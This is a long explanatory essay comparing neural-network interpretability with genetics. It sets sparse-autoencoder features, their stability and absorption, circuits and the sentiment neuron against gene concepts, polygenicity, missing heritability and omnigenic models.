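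A feature's strength is more like gene expression, the amount of a gene's product in a given cell, than like an allele count. Feature strength and gene expression both change from moment to moment and place to place. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) built on this resemblance in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They treated pieces of text as cells and, in place of gene expression, measured how each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, was involved in predicting the next token.

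Geneticists who study people can't assign alleles, so they mostly rely on existing variation. It helps a little that chance decides which of a parent's two alleles a child receives. A feature's activity isn't randomized in this way, because it depends on the text, but network researchers can make up for this with ablation and steering. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying networks instead of brains. Researchers can record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, and can remove or rewrite parts of the network. They can also all study the same network. For example, anyone in Olah's circle could look up unit 447 in a certain layer of the image model InceptionV1 and find a car detector.

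There are two catches. A result from one model, a bit like a result from one person, may not hold in the next. Also, a researcher can set a feature to a strength that no text would produce, whereas every allele a geneticist studies occurs in living people. Templeton and colleagues did this with the bridge feature.

### Variance explained and the effect of a change

Because geneticists mostly observe and network researchers can intervene, they tend to report different quantities. Geneticists often report the share of a trait's variance that a variant explains, whereas researchers who steer a model report how much its output changes. Either quantity can be tiny when the other is large.

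The variance explained by a variant is 2p(1−p)β². A person's allele count is the sum of two independent draws, one from each parent, and each draw gives the allele with probability p. Each draw has variance p(1−p), so the count has variance 2p(1−p). Each copy shifts the trait by β, so the count is multiplied by β and its variance by β².

Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.0005 and each copy raises a trait by 2 standard deviations. The variance explained is 2 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 × 4, or about 0.004. If the trait is height, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters, the allele makes the one person in a thousand who carries it 14 centimeters taller, but it explains only 0.4% of the variation in height. An allele with a frequency of one half would explain just as much with an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, or about 6 millimeters.

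The same arithmetic works for a hypothetical feature that is active on one token in 10,000, always at the same strength, and raises some measure of the output by 5 standard deviations when active. The feature is either on or off, so there is one draw instead of two, and it explains 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 25, or 0.25%, of the variance. Ablating it lowers the output by 5 standard deviations on the tokens where it was active, but by only 0.0005 on average over all tokens. Forcing it on everywhere would raise the output by 5 standard deviations on almost every token, if the later layers respond to it in unfamiliar text as they do in its usual contexts. A researcher could accurately call this feature negligible or very powerful, depending on which of these numbers they mean.

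A gene or feature can also be essential without explaining any variance. If everyone alive has the same version of a gene, it explains none of the variance in any trait, even if an embryo without it would die. Likewise, a feature with the same strength on every token would explain none of the variance in the output, but removing it might still ruin the model's predictions.

Wang and colleagues studied a small model with 16 attention heads, which gave them 16 measurements for each piece of text. At the end of training, about 95% of the variance lay along a single axis, which reflected whether the heads in general favored or opposed a token. Text in which the model could continue a repeated sequence, such as a second "the cat", separated from other text along the next axis. The heads that handle such repetition are among the best-understood parts of language models, and anyone who kept only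 the first axis would have missed much of what distinguishes their behavior.

An SAE's reconstruction score measures how much of the variance in the activations it explains, not how much the unexplained part affects the output, so it is the wrong measure for someone worried about rare dangerous behavior. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which doesn't mean they missed 35% of what the model has learned. The remainder could be mostly unimportant, or it could include something rare that determines the output when it occurs. To find out, a researcher has to remove the remainder and see what the model gets wrong.

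### When a correction carries over

Genomes and networks differ in too many ways for a resemblance between a finding about features and a finding about genes to be enough. From here on, a correction carries over only if networks also have the cause that made it necessary in biology, or a substitute, meaning something else that creates the same problem in the same way.

Dominance has no counterpart in a dictionary of features. Geneticists sometimes have to correct the additive model because two copies of an allele do not always have twice the effect of one. This problem arises because people carry two copies of the genome, whereas a dictionary has only one copy of each entry. Strong activity in a feature might still have less than double the effect of weak activity, but the genetics of dominance would not help predict when.

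Linkage disequilibrium has a plausible counterpart in networks. Neighboring variants tend to be inherited together because they sit close to each other on the same DNA molecule. Dictionary entries have no neighbors in that sense, but the concepts they represent can occur together in text. For example, text about the Golden Gate Bridge often mentions San Francisco, so a feature for one could easily be mistaken for a feature for the other. Experiments are still needed to show whether this misleads researchers in practice, and how often.

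The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank compares cells with machine learning systems in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025) and finds no well-developed theory that predicts where the two must differ. He therefore proposes collecting comparisons case by case, using what works in one field to suggest what to look for in the other. Researchers can use such comparisons to form hypotheses about neural networks, but they have to test those hypotheses on the networks themselves.

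The test also guards against superficial matches. Suppose an SAE has fifty entries for one concept, much as a trait has many genes. A trait can have many genes because many processes in the body affect it, but the fifty entries might exist only because the researcher chose a large dictionary and the sparsity penalty favored narrow entries. The number of entries would then reflect the SAE rather than the network.

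## Whether genes and features are fixed units

Anyone who counts the genes behind a trait, or the features behind a concept, has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Geneticists have revised where they draw these boundaries several times, and researchers who study neural networks still disagree about whether features have definite boundaries.

### How the gene came apart

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever parents pass on that makes a difference to their offspring, without taking a position on what it was made of. Geneticists came to picture genes as beads on a string. Each bead was the smallest thing that could mutate, the smallest thing that could move between chromosomes, and the smallest thing with a function. In the 1950s the American biologist Seymour Benzer crossed thousands of mutants of a virus that infects bacteria and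 found that these three units have different sizes. Chromosomes can exchange pieces in the middle of a gene, nearly down to single letters.

In 1977 two teams discovered that many genes come in pieces. The cell copies the whole stretch of DNA into RNA, cuts out the segments between the pieces and joins the rest, often in more than one way. One fruit fly gene, Dscam, could in principle yield 38,016 different proteins. Also in 1977, Frederick Sanger's team published the complete sequence of a small virus in which some genes overlap, so that the same stretch of DNA codes for parts of two proteins.

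DNA that controls genes is even harder to assign. The human gene SHH helps to shape the hand, and one of its switches is about a million letters away, inside a different gene. Changing one letter of the switch can cause an extra finger. The switch could reasonably count as part of SHH, part of the gene around it or part of neither. In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues defined a gene as the union of the DNA sequences that code for a coherent set of proteins or working RNAs, which may overlap. Their definition leaves out such switches. The definition also affects how many genes there are. Humans have about 20,000 genes for proteins, but catalogues that include genes for RNAs list more than twice as many.

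The philosopher Lenny Moss argued in 2003 that biologists had been using the word "gene" for two different ideas. He called a gene defined by its trait Gene-P (P for preformationism). You can predict eye color from "the gene for blue eyes", but the phrase doesn't identify a sequence, because any change that keeps the iris from making much brown pigment would qualify. He called a gene defined by its sequence Gene-D, a resource for development. The CFTR gene codes for a channel that lets salt cross cell membranes. Everyone has this gene, and no particular trait follows from having it. "The gene for cystic fibrosis" is a Gene-P, and it covers hundreds of different ways in which CFTR can fail. Moss thought both ideas were useful, but that it was a mistake to merge them into the idea of a specific piece of DNA that guarantees a specific trait.

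Throughout all this, geneticists could still locate what they were studying in the DNA itself. Two geneticists may disagree about whether the distant switch is part of SHH, but they can both give its position and read the same letters there in another person's DNA.

### What could anchor a feature

Moss's distinction applies fairly well to features. A feature's label is like a Gene-P, since it names a concept without specifying a direction, and the direction is like a Gene-D. But the direction is a poor basis for treating the feature as a fixed unit, because it belongs to the SAE, and nothing in the activations shows where one component stops and another starts.

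A feature could also be identified by the inputs that activate it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples. By this definition, a unit that responds to both tigers and cars has learned a valid concept, and it looks polysemantic only because people have no word for that set. This makes a feature's meaning precise, but retraining the dictionary may change the sets.

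If independent attempts keep finding the same features, something in the activations is probably responsible. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and almost the same sparse codes, apart from the order and sign of the entries. They consider this a minimum requirement for uncovering a network's true mechanism, because two conflicting accounts can't both be right. It isn't sufficient, though, since every run could make the same mistake.

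Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where they call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). The strong feature hypothesis requires units of roughly this kind.

### Splitting and absorption

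In feature splitting, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This need not be a problem, since a larger dictionary can describe the same thing in more detail.

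Feature absorption is worse, because a feature that seems to have a clear meaning fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track a word's first letter in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary, an entry was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate entry for "short" had a direction that included a component for beginning with S. Ablating this entry greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but ablating it had little effect once they had removed the first-letter component from its direction. So the model did represent the fact that "short" begins with S, but the SAE included that information in the entry for "short" instead of activating the entry for S.

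The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "begins with S" and "is the word short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. If the SAE has one entry for each, the word "short" needs both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If the second entry's direction is instead the sum of the two, that entry can represent "short" alone. The sum has length √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still exact. Training therefore favors the second version, in which the "begins with S" entry stays inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, it absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one.

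"A is for Absorption" tested hundreds of SAEs on three language models and found absorption in every one. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other entry clearly takes over.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving entries between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. If adding an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the entry represents something the smaller one lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing. They found entries of both kinds. An example of the first is an entry for the phrase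 "make sure" in the 1,536-entry dictionary, which had no close counterpart in the 768-entry one.

To test whether dictionary entries are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, as if those were activations. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and they came from an SAE that was also trained to be sparse, so they may be no more atomic than the features they replaced.

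### The same data with a different seed

Changes of dictionary size could be harmless if every run at a given size found the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Both members of a pair saw the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired up their entries to make the overall similarity as high as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its detecting direction and its dictionary direction both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At 0.7 the angle is about 45 degrees, so this is a fairly generous test.)

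The two SAEs shared 42% of their entries when each had about 33,000 and was trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. They shared only 30% when each had 131,000 entries and was trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had not appeared in any other. Many of these unmatched entries had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

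Later work shows that the overlap depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched entries with a suitable design, and urged the field to report such figures routinely. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), 64% of entries recurred in all three runs on a small model when the SAE could use 64 entries per token. Only 3% did when it could use 256, partly because most entries were then hardly ever active. The amount of training data also matters, and good reconstruction doesn't show that the entries are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the reconstruction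 was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the entries strictly matched. After 50 million, 29% did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few entries were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable entries damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their being active less often. Among the labels of unstable entries, 39% mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable entries.

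Nelson and colleagues proved that even two SAEs with the same dictionary of directions and equally good reconstructions can use different entries for the same activation. This is roughly like two laboratories agreeing on the list of human genetic variants but not on which ones a particular person carries. On Pythia 160M, matched directions from two standard SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81, yet only about 40% of the entries that either SAE used on a token were used by both. Allowing entries to have negative strengths raised this overlap to 63%.

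### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that fixed units may nonetheless exist. They assume that every representation is a sum of directions from one large dictionary, with at most K of them active on any input, and that the directions are distinct enough for the code to be recoverable. They call these directions atoms.

They first prove that the atoms are unique if the inputs explore the possible combinations richly enough. No other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K entries at a time, and a dictionary with fewer entries overall has to use at least 2K of them on some input. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" to save space. When a tree appears on its own, the person needs two words to describe it, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".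 Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been more economical.

Real SAEs have fewer entries than there are atoms, and they only approximate the activations. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms except the m most common. If a dictionary of size m does nearly as well as possible and allows the right number of active entries, it recovers every atom whose frequency is at least C × T(m), for some constant C. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more of the same list, starting with the most common atoms.

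The theorem guarantees only a small share of the atoms. If the frequency of the atom at rank i is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees about √(m/C) atoms. If C were 1, that would be 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 (1.6%) and 362 in one of 131,072 (0.3%). Because the guaranteed share shrinks as the dictionary grows, Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less doesn't refute the theory.

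Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. The first was that many features of small dictionaries persist in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger sizes, again at a similarity of 0.7. The second was that SAEs trained on different data share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets. Similarity between the datasets is unlikely to fully explain these matches, because with principal component analysis, an older method that picks the directions with the most variance, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually close to none.

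The third and most surprising prediction was that broad features that disappear through splitting should return in large enough dictionaries. A small dictionary might have room for only one entry about pets. With room for two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no entry covers all pets. With three, it has room for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues call the mixed entries molecules. They found this pattern for text that begins with the letter "a". In a dictionary of 512 entries, one entry caught 96% of the cases that begin with "ab". At 2,048 entries, the best entry for "a" caught only 24% of those cases, and at 131,072 it caught 95%. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many entries per input as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active entries causes much of the splitting.

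This accounts for much of the earlier evidence. Small dictionaries are incomplete because they lack the rarer atoms, and an entry like the one for Einstein may be a molecule. But the theorems assume that atoms exist, and the observed 70% persistence is far more than they guarantee, so something they leave out must contribute to it. The experiments also used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. Paulo and Belrose, and most of the others, studied activations inside models that predict the next token. Peng and colleagues name such models as a natural next step.

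### Concepts as curved surfaces

The atomic theory assumes that each concept has a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts are instead curved surfaces, or manifolds. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colors form a bowl, with hue varying around the bowl. Nearby points have similar meanings. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the center of the "Wednesday" region to the center of "Thursday", the model's output also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

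An SAE could represent such a surface in two ways. The loop of weekdays lies in a space of few dimensions, so a small, fixed group of entries could reconstruct every point on it by varying in strength. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Alternatively, each entry could cover one patch of the surface, with a different entry active for each weekday. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant entries share each surface. For calendar years, some entries were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade.

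If this is right, it explains why different seeds give different features. Two SAEs could divide the color bowl differently and both be correct, just as the same floor can be tiled in different ways. The surface would be fixed, but the individual entries that divide it would not.

Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce the same shapes. If the features for neighboring dates tend to be active together, the activations form a curve even though each feature is a separate direction. They found small sets of features that reproduce such curves for dates and colors.

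### What would decide between them

The most informative experiment would apply Peng and colleagues' method to the activations of a language model, with many seeds at each dictionary size, and follow a concept that varies continuously, such as hue. The three positions lead to different expectations:

| Position | What recurs with a new seed | What a larger dictionary does to the entries for hue |
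|---|---|---|
| Atoms | The common entries, one by one | Division stops at some point, with the same boundaries in every run |
| Curved surfaces | The shape as a whole, but not the entries | Each entry covers an ever narrower band, with boundaries that differ between runs |
| No fixed units | Little beyond what good reconstruction requires | New divisions that depend on the SAE's settings |

Existing results count against the most extreme form of the last position, at least for small models. Most of Gerasimov and colleagues' entries recurred individually. Lim and colleagues also checked that matched entries were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-best match, so the matched entries did not merely point in similar directions.

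The unstable entries are harder to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they lie in a lower-dimensional region of activation space that is much the same in every run. One would expect this if the entries were tiles on a surface, but the researchers got the same result in a simulation where the true features were ordinary directions crowded into a few dimensions. A reproducible region is therefore compatible with both atoms and surfaces, which is why the boundaries between entries matter.

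Whether features are fixed units may also depend on the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge is a single thing and could well have one indivisible feature, whereas no natural boundary separates one shade of blue from the next.

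## Many genes per trait, many features per concept

A trait could depend on thousands of genes, and a concept on hundreds of features, even if every gene and feature were a well-defined unit. The evidence for this is overwhelming for most human traits but weaker for networks, where the number of features per concept depends partly on which units researchers choose.

### Fisher's argument

In the early 1900s, Mendel's followers studied traits that come in distinct kinds, such as the green or yellow color of peas. A rival group, the biometricians, studied traits that vary continuously, such as height, and doubted that Mendel's discrete factors could produce them. The British statistician Ronald Fisher largely settled the dispute in 1918 by showing that enough discrete factors together produce a smooth bell curve.

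Suppose that n variants affect height, that each has two equally common alleles, and that every copy of the taller allele adds β. Each variant then contributes β²/2 to the variance in height, and n independent variants contribute nβ²/2. If height has a standard deviation of 7 centimeters and a heritability of 0.8, its genetic variance is about 39 square centimeters. If one variant accounted for all of it, β would be nearly 9 centimeters and people's heights would fall into three clumps. With 10,000 variants, β would be 0.9 millimeters and the clumps would disappear. Geneticists call the limiting case, with infinitely many variants that each have an infinitesimally small effect, the infinitesimal model.

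Breeders used the model with great success, but it does not predict how many variants affect a real trait. For most of the twentieth century, geneticists expected a handful of variants with moderate effects, as Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) recount in *An expanded view of complex traits*. In 1999, a team that had searched the genomes of autistic siblings with little success concluded that perhaps 15 or more regions were involved, a strikingly high number at the time.

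### Missing heritability and the map of height

Around 2009, geneticists had found 40 significant regions for height that together explained only 5% of its heritability. For type 2 diabetes, 18 regions explained 6%, according to *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019). The unexplained share became known as missing heritability.

Some of the missing heritability could have come from heritability estimates that were too high. Many of these estimates came from twin studies, which compare identical twins with non-identical twins, who on average share half as much of the DNA that varies between people. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) points out that this method assumes identical twins do not also have more similar environments than non-identical twins. If they do, the method may overestimate heritability.

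Most of the heritability that seemed to be missing was in variants with effects too small to pass the significance threshold. Boyle and colleagues showed this for height by taking the direction of each variant's effect from one large study and checking it in a separate group of people. The directions tended to agree even for variants with p-values as high as 0.5, which individually would be dismissed as noise. The typical variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimeters, about a tenth of the difference for significant variants. The researchers estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height.

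Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, studied 5.4 million people. They also reanalyzed earlier and smaller samples to see how discoveries grow with sample size. These are their figures for people of European ancestry:

| People | Significant variants | Share of the genome close to one |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
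| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |

The analysis of all ancestries found 12,111 variants associated with height, in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, the variants predicted 40% of the variation in height, and the segments contained nearly all the heritability that common variants can explain. Segments around a random set of otherwise similar variants contained only about 27% of that heritability.

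Yengo and colleagues' study of height implicated only part of the genome, although some geneticists had predicted that a large enough study would implicate practically all of it. Their map is also hard to reconcile with Boyle and colleagues' estimate that most stretches of 100,000 letters contain a variant that affects height, unless the effects outside the mapped segments are extremely small. A sample of about 250,000 people was enough to find the broad biological processes involved, and adding millions more people mostly revealed more places in the genome that influence the same processes.

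The remaining gap has narrowed since then. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the complete genomes of 347,630 people in Britain, which include many rare variants that DNA chips miss. Across 34 traits, the variants captured on average 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For 15 traits, the two estimates did not differ significantly. They did for height, at 0.71 from genomes and 0.88 from relatives. For the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, genomes captured about a third of the heritability estimated from relatives. Geneticists can be confident of a trait's total heritability without knowing most of the variants that contribute to it.

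### Core and peripheral genes

Many of the genes that affect a trait seem to have nothing to do with it, and it is harder to understand why. Boyle and colleagues found that, in schizophrenia and two autoimmune diseases, genes with relevant functions, such as immune response, contributed only modestly more than their share of the heritability. The category that contributed most was simply the largest one, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins. Activity in the right tissue did matter. For schizophrenia, genes active specifically in tissues other than the brain contributed little or nothing.

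They proposed the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes act directly on the trait. The other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral, and affect the trait by altering how much of the core genes' products the cell makes. Because genes regulate one another through a dense network, nearly every active gene is only a few steps from a core gene. Each peripheral gene has a tiny effect, but peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1.

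Liu and colleagues turned this into a formula. They treated the trait as a weighted sum of the activity of the core genes, so its variance is the sum of their separate variances plus a term for every pair that tends to rise and fall together. With many core genes, the pairs contribute most of the variance. If 100 core genes each contribute a variance of 1 and any two have a correlation of 0.1, the separate variances add up to 100, but the 4,950 pairs contribute 0.2 each, or 990 in total. Correlations like this come mostly from peripheral genes that regulate many core genes. Liu and colleagues also collected estimates that about 70% of the heritability of a typical gene's activity comes from variants far from the gene in the genome.

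Naomi Wray and colleagues replied to the original proposal in 2018. They agreed that common diseases are highly polygenic, but they doubted that each has a small set of core genes. The body has many back-up mechanisms, and patients with the same diagnosis may carry very different combinations of risk variants. They therefore thought that geneticists should not design their studies around the search for core genes, and that dividing patients into more similar groups would be more useful.

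The line between core and peripheral genes is hard to draw. In 2017 Boyle and colleagues gave IRX3 and IRX5, two genes that influence how fat cells develop, as examples of core genes for obesity. In 2019, under a stricter definition, Liu and colleagues listed the same two as likely peripheral genes that regulate many core ones. More recently, *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* found that coordinated effects of peripheral genes on core genes are widespread. That supports the idea that peripheral genes act through core genes, but the analysis was qualitative and did not establish how much of the heritability comes from these effects.

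### The effective number of contributors

A trait with 12,111 listed variants could still depend mostly on one of them. A better measure than the raw count is the effective number of contributors, 1/Σs², where s is each contributor's share of the total and the shares add up to 1. If one gene has a share of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the sum of squares is 0.811 and the effective number is 1.2, whereas for a hundred genes with equal shares it is 100.

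The early results for height give a rough lower limit on the effective number. If the first 40 regions were the largest and accounted for 5% of the heritability, every other region accounts for at most their average, 0.125%. Even if one region had nearly the whole 5%, the sum of the squared shares could be no more than 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.00125, or about 0.0037. The effective number is therefore at least 270, and probably much higher.

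For networks, the formula works if researchers can divide an output into separate contributions, though they must first convert any negative contributions to positive shares. The formula fails when contributors duplicate one another. Suppose ten neurons carry identical copies of a signal. Each neuron appears to have a share of 0 if researchers remove it alone, because the other nine still carry the signal, but a share of 1 if they keep it and remove the rest.

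### The sentiment neuron

Something similar happened with a famous neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model with 4,096 internal units only to predict the next character, or part of a character, in more than 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the units' values whether a review was positive or negative. On movie reviews, the classifier was 92.88% accurate using all 4,096 units, while a cutoff on one unit alone was 92.30% accurate. They inferred that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

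They also backed this up by intervening on the unit. The model wrote positive reviews when they held the unit at 1 and mostly negative ones when they held it at −1. It seemed as good an example as any of a unit "for" a concept.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tried the step that the original study had left out. Using the same model, they deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and trained the classifier again. The table shows its accuracy on four collections of reviews:

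| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford sentences | Short movie reviews | Customer reviews | Long movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

On the long movie reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the neuron alone achieves 98% of the improvement over guessing, but deleting it loses only 1% of that improvement. The neuron's share therefore depends on whether we measure it by using the neuron alone or by deleting it.

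Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most beat the sentiment neuron, and a few other single units nearly matched it. When they retrained the language model from scratch, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with its sign reversed so that high values meant negative sentiment. Training this kind of model therefore seems to regularly produce a prominent sentiment unit, even though much of the same information is available in other units.

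Their experiment contradicts the claim that almost all the information about sentiment is in one neuron. But it tested what a classifier can read from the model, which may differ from what the model uses to write. They did not delete the neuron and then have the model generate reviews, so their results do not contradict Radford and colleagues' finding that the neuron can control the sentiment of the text.

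### Circuits

Later researchers looked for the complete set of components behind a behavior. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They estimated how much each feature affected the model's choice, kept the features with the largest effects and checked how much of the behavior remained. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are". About 100 features and other components accounted for most of the behavior in the small model Pythia 70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining even half of the behavior with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because a feature circuit could also include the SAE's reconstruction error, a whole vector of unexplained activity that counts as one component.

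In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces its response to a single prompt. The researchers replace part of the model's computation with a dictionary of features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. After they discard the weaker contributions, a graph often still has hundreds of features, so they sort these by hand into groups with related meanings. In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A group of features for Texas leads to a group for Austin, so the single step "Texas" in the explanation stands for a collection of features.

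*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) revisits both tasks without a dictionary. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, and small sets of neurons handled steps such as going from a city to its state. So most of the features' apparent advantage in the earlier comparison may have come from how researchers chose the neurons.

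These counts are far below the thousands of variants for height, but the two aren't directly comparable, because researchers deliberately leave small contributions out of a circuit, while a heritability estimate adds them all up. A closer comparison would be the number of variants that account for half the heritability of height.

### Does the length of the list come from the method?

A long list of features from any single dictionary may reflect only the dictionary's size, and this applies to the counts from feature circuits and attribution graphs. If a larger SAE splits one feature into ten equally important ones, the effective number of features rises from 1 to 10.

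It does not apply to neurons, which are part of the model. But a count of neurons has a similar weakness. Suppose a concept has a single direction, spread evenly over 100 neurons. Counting neurons gives 100 contributors, while using a dictionary that includes that direction gives one. Donnelly and Roegiest refuted the idea that sentiment has a single neuron, but it may still have a single direction, since their classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which amounts to reading one direction.

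Genomics has less of this problem. Linkage disequilibrium makes it hard to tell which of several neighboring variants matters, but the variants have fixed positions in the DNA, and researchers can't reduce 12,111 of them to one by choosing different axes. To make a comparable claim about a network, researchers would need to keep the model and task fixed, train dictionaries of many sizes, and see whether the effective number levels off. If it keeps growing with dictionary size, they can learn little about the model from it.

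The breadth of the task is another possible explanation. Diabetes, for example, depends on fat storage, blood lipids and the cells that make insulin, so the genes that affect any of these affect diabetes too. Breadth is not enough to explain polygenicity, though, because *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even the level of urate, a single chemical in the blood, can be hugely polygenic. Similarly, choosing between "is" and "are" is about as narrow as a language task gets, yet it takes around 100 neurons. This is partly because the task is broader than it looks. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the model has to find the right noun and ignore the nearer one. Variety among prompts cannot explain the size of an attribution graph, because each graph covers only one prompt.

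### Do networks have the same causes?

Geneticists have proposed at least three reasons for extreme polygenicity. The simplest is that mutations in many parts of the genome can disturb a trait, so variants that affect it accumulate in all those parts. *Multi-ancestry GWAS of age-related hearing loss identifies 140 loci* found a correlation of 0.91 between the heritability on each chromosome and the chromosome's length, which fits this explanation.

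Network training has a plausible substitute for mutation, because it adjusts all the weights at once. Suppose that 100 units carry the same signal and the output is a weighted sum of them. If the weights start at zero, training raises them all equally, and each unit ends up contributing a hundredth of the output, even though one unit would have been enough. This equal split depends on the signals being about equally strong. If one unit's signal is ten times as strong as each of the others, its weight also grows ten times as fast, so it contributes 100 times as much as any other unit. That is about half the output, and the effective number of units drops from 100 to about 4. Training can therefore produce both contributions spread across many units and a prominent sentiment neuron.

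The second proposed cause is natural selection against large effects. *Widespread signatures of natural selection across human complex traits* found evidence in many traits that selection removes harmful mutations with large effects or keeps them rare. This leaves a great many variants with small effects, a pattern that *Contextualizing genetic risk score for disease screening and rare variant discovery* describes as a flattening of heritability across the genome. This is one reason even a vital gene may explain little of a trait's variance.

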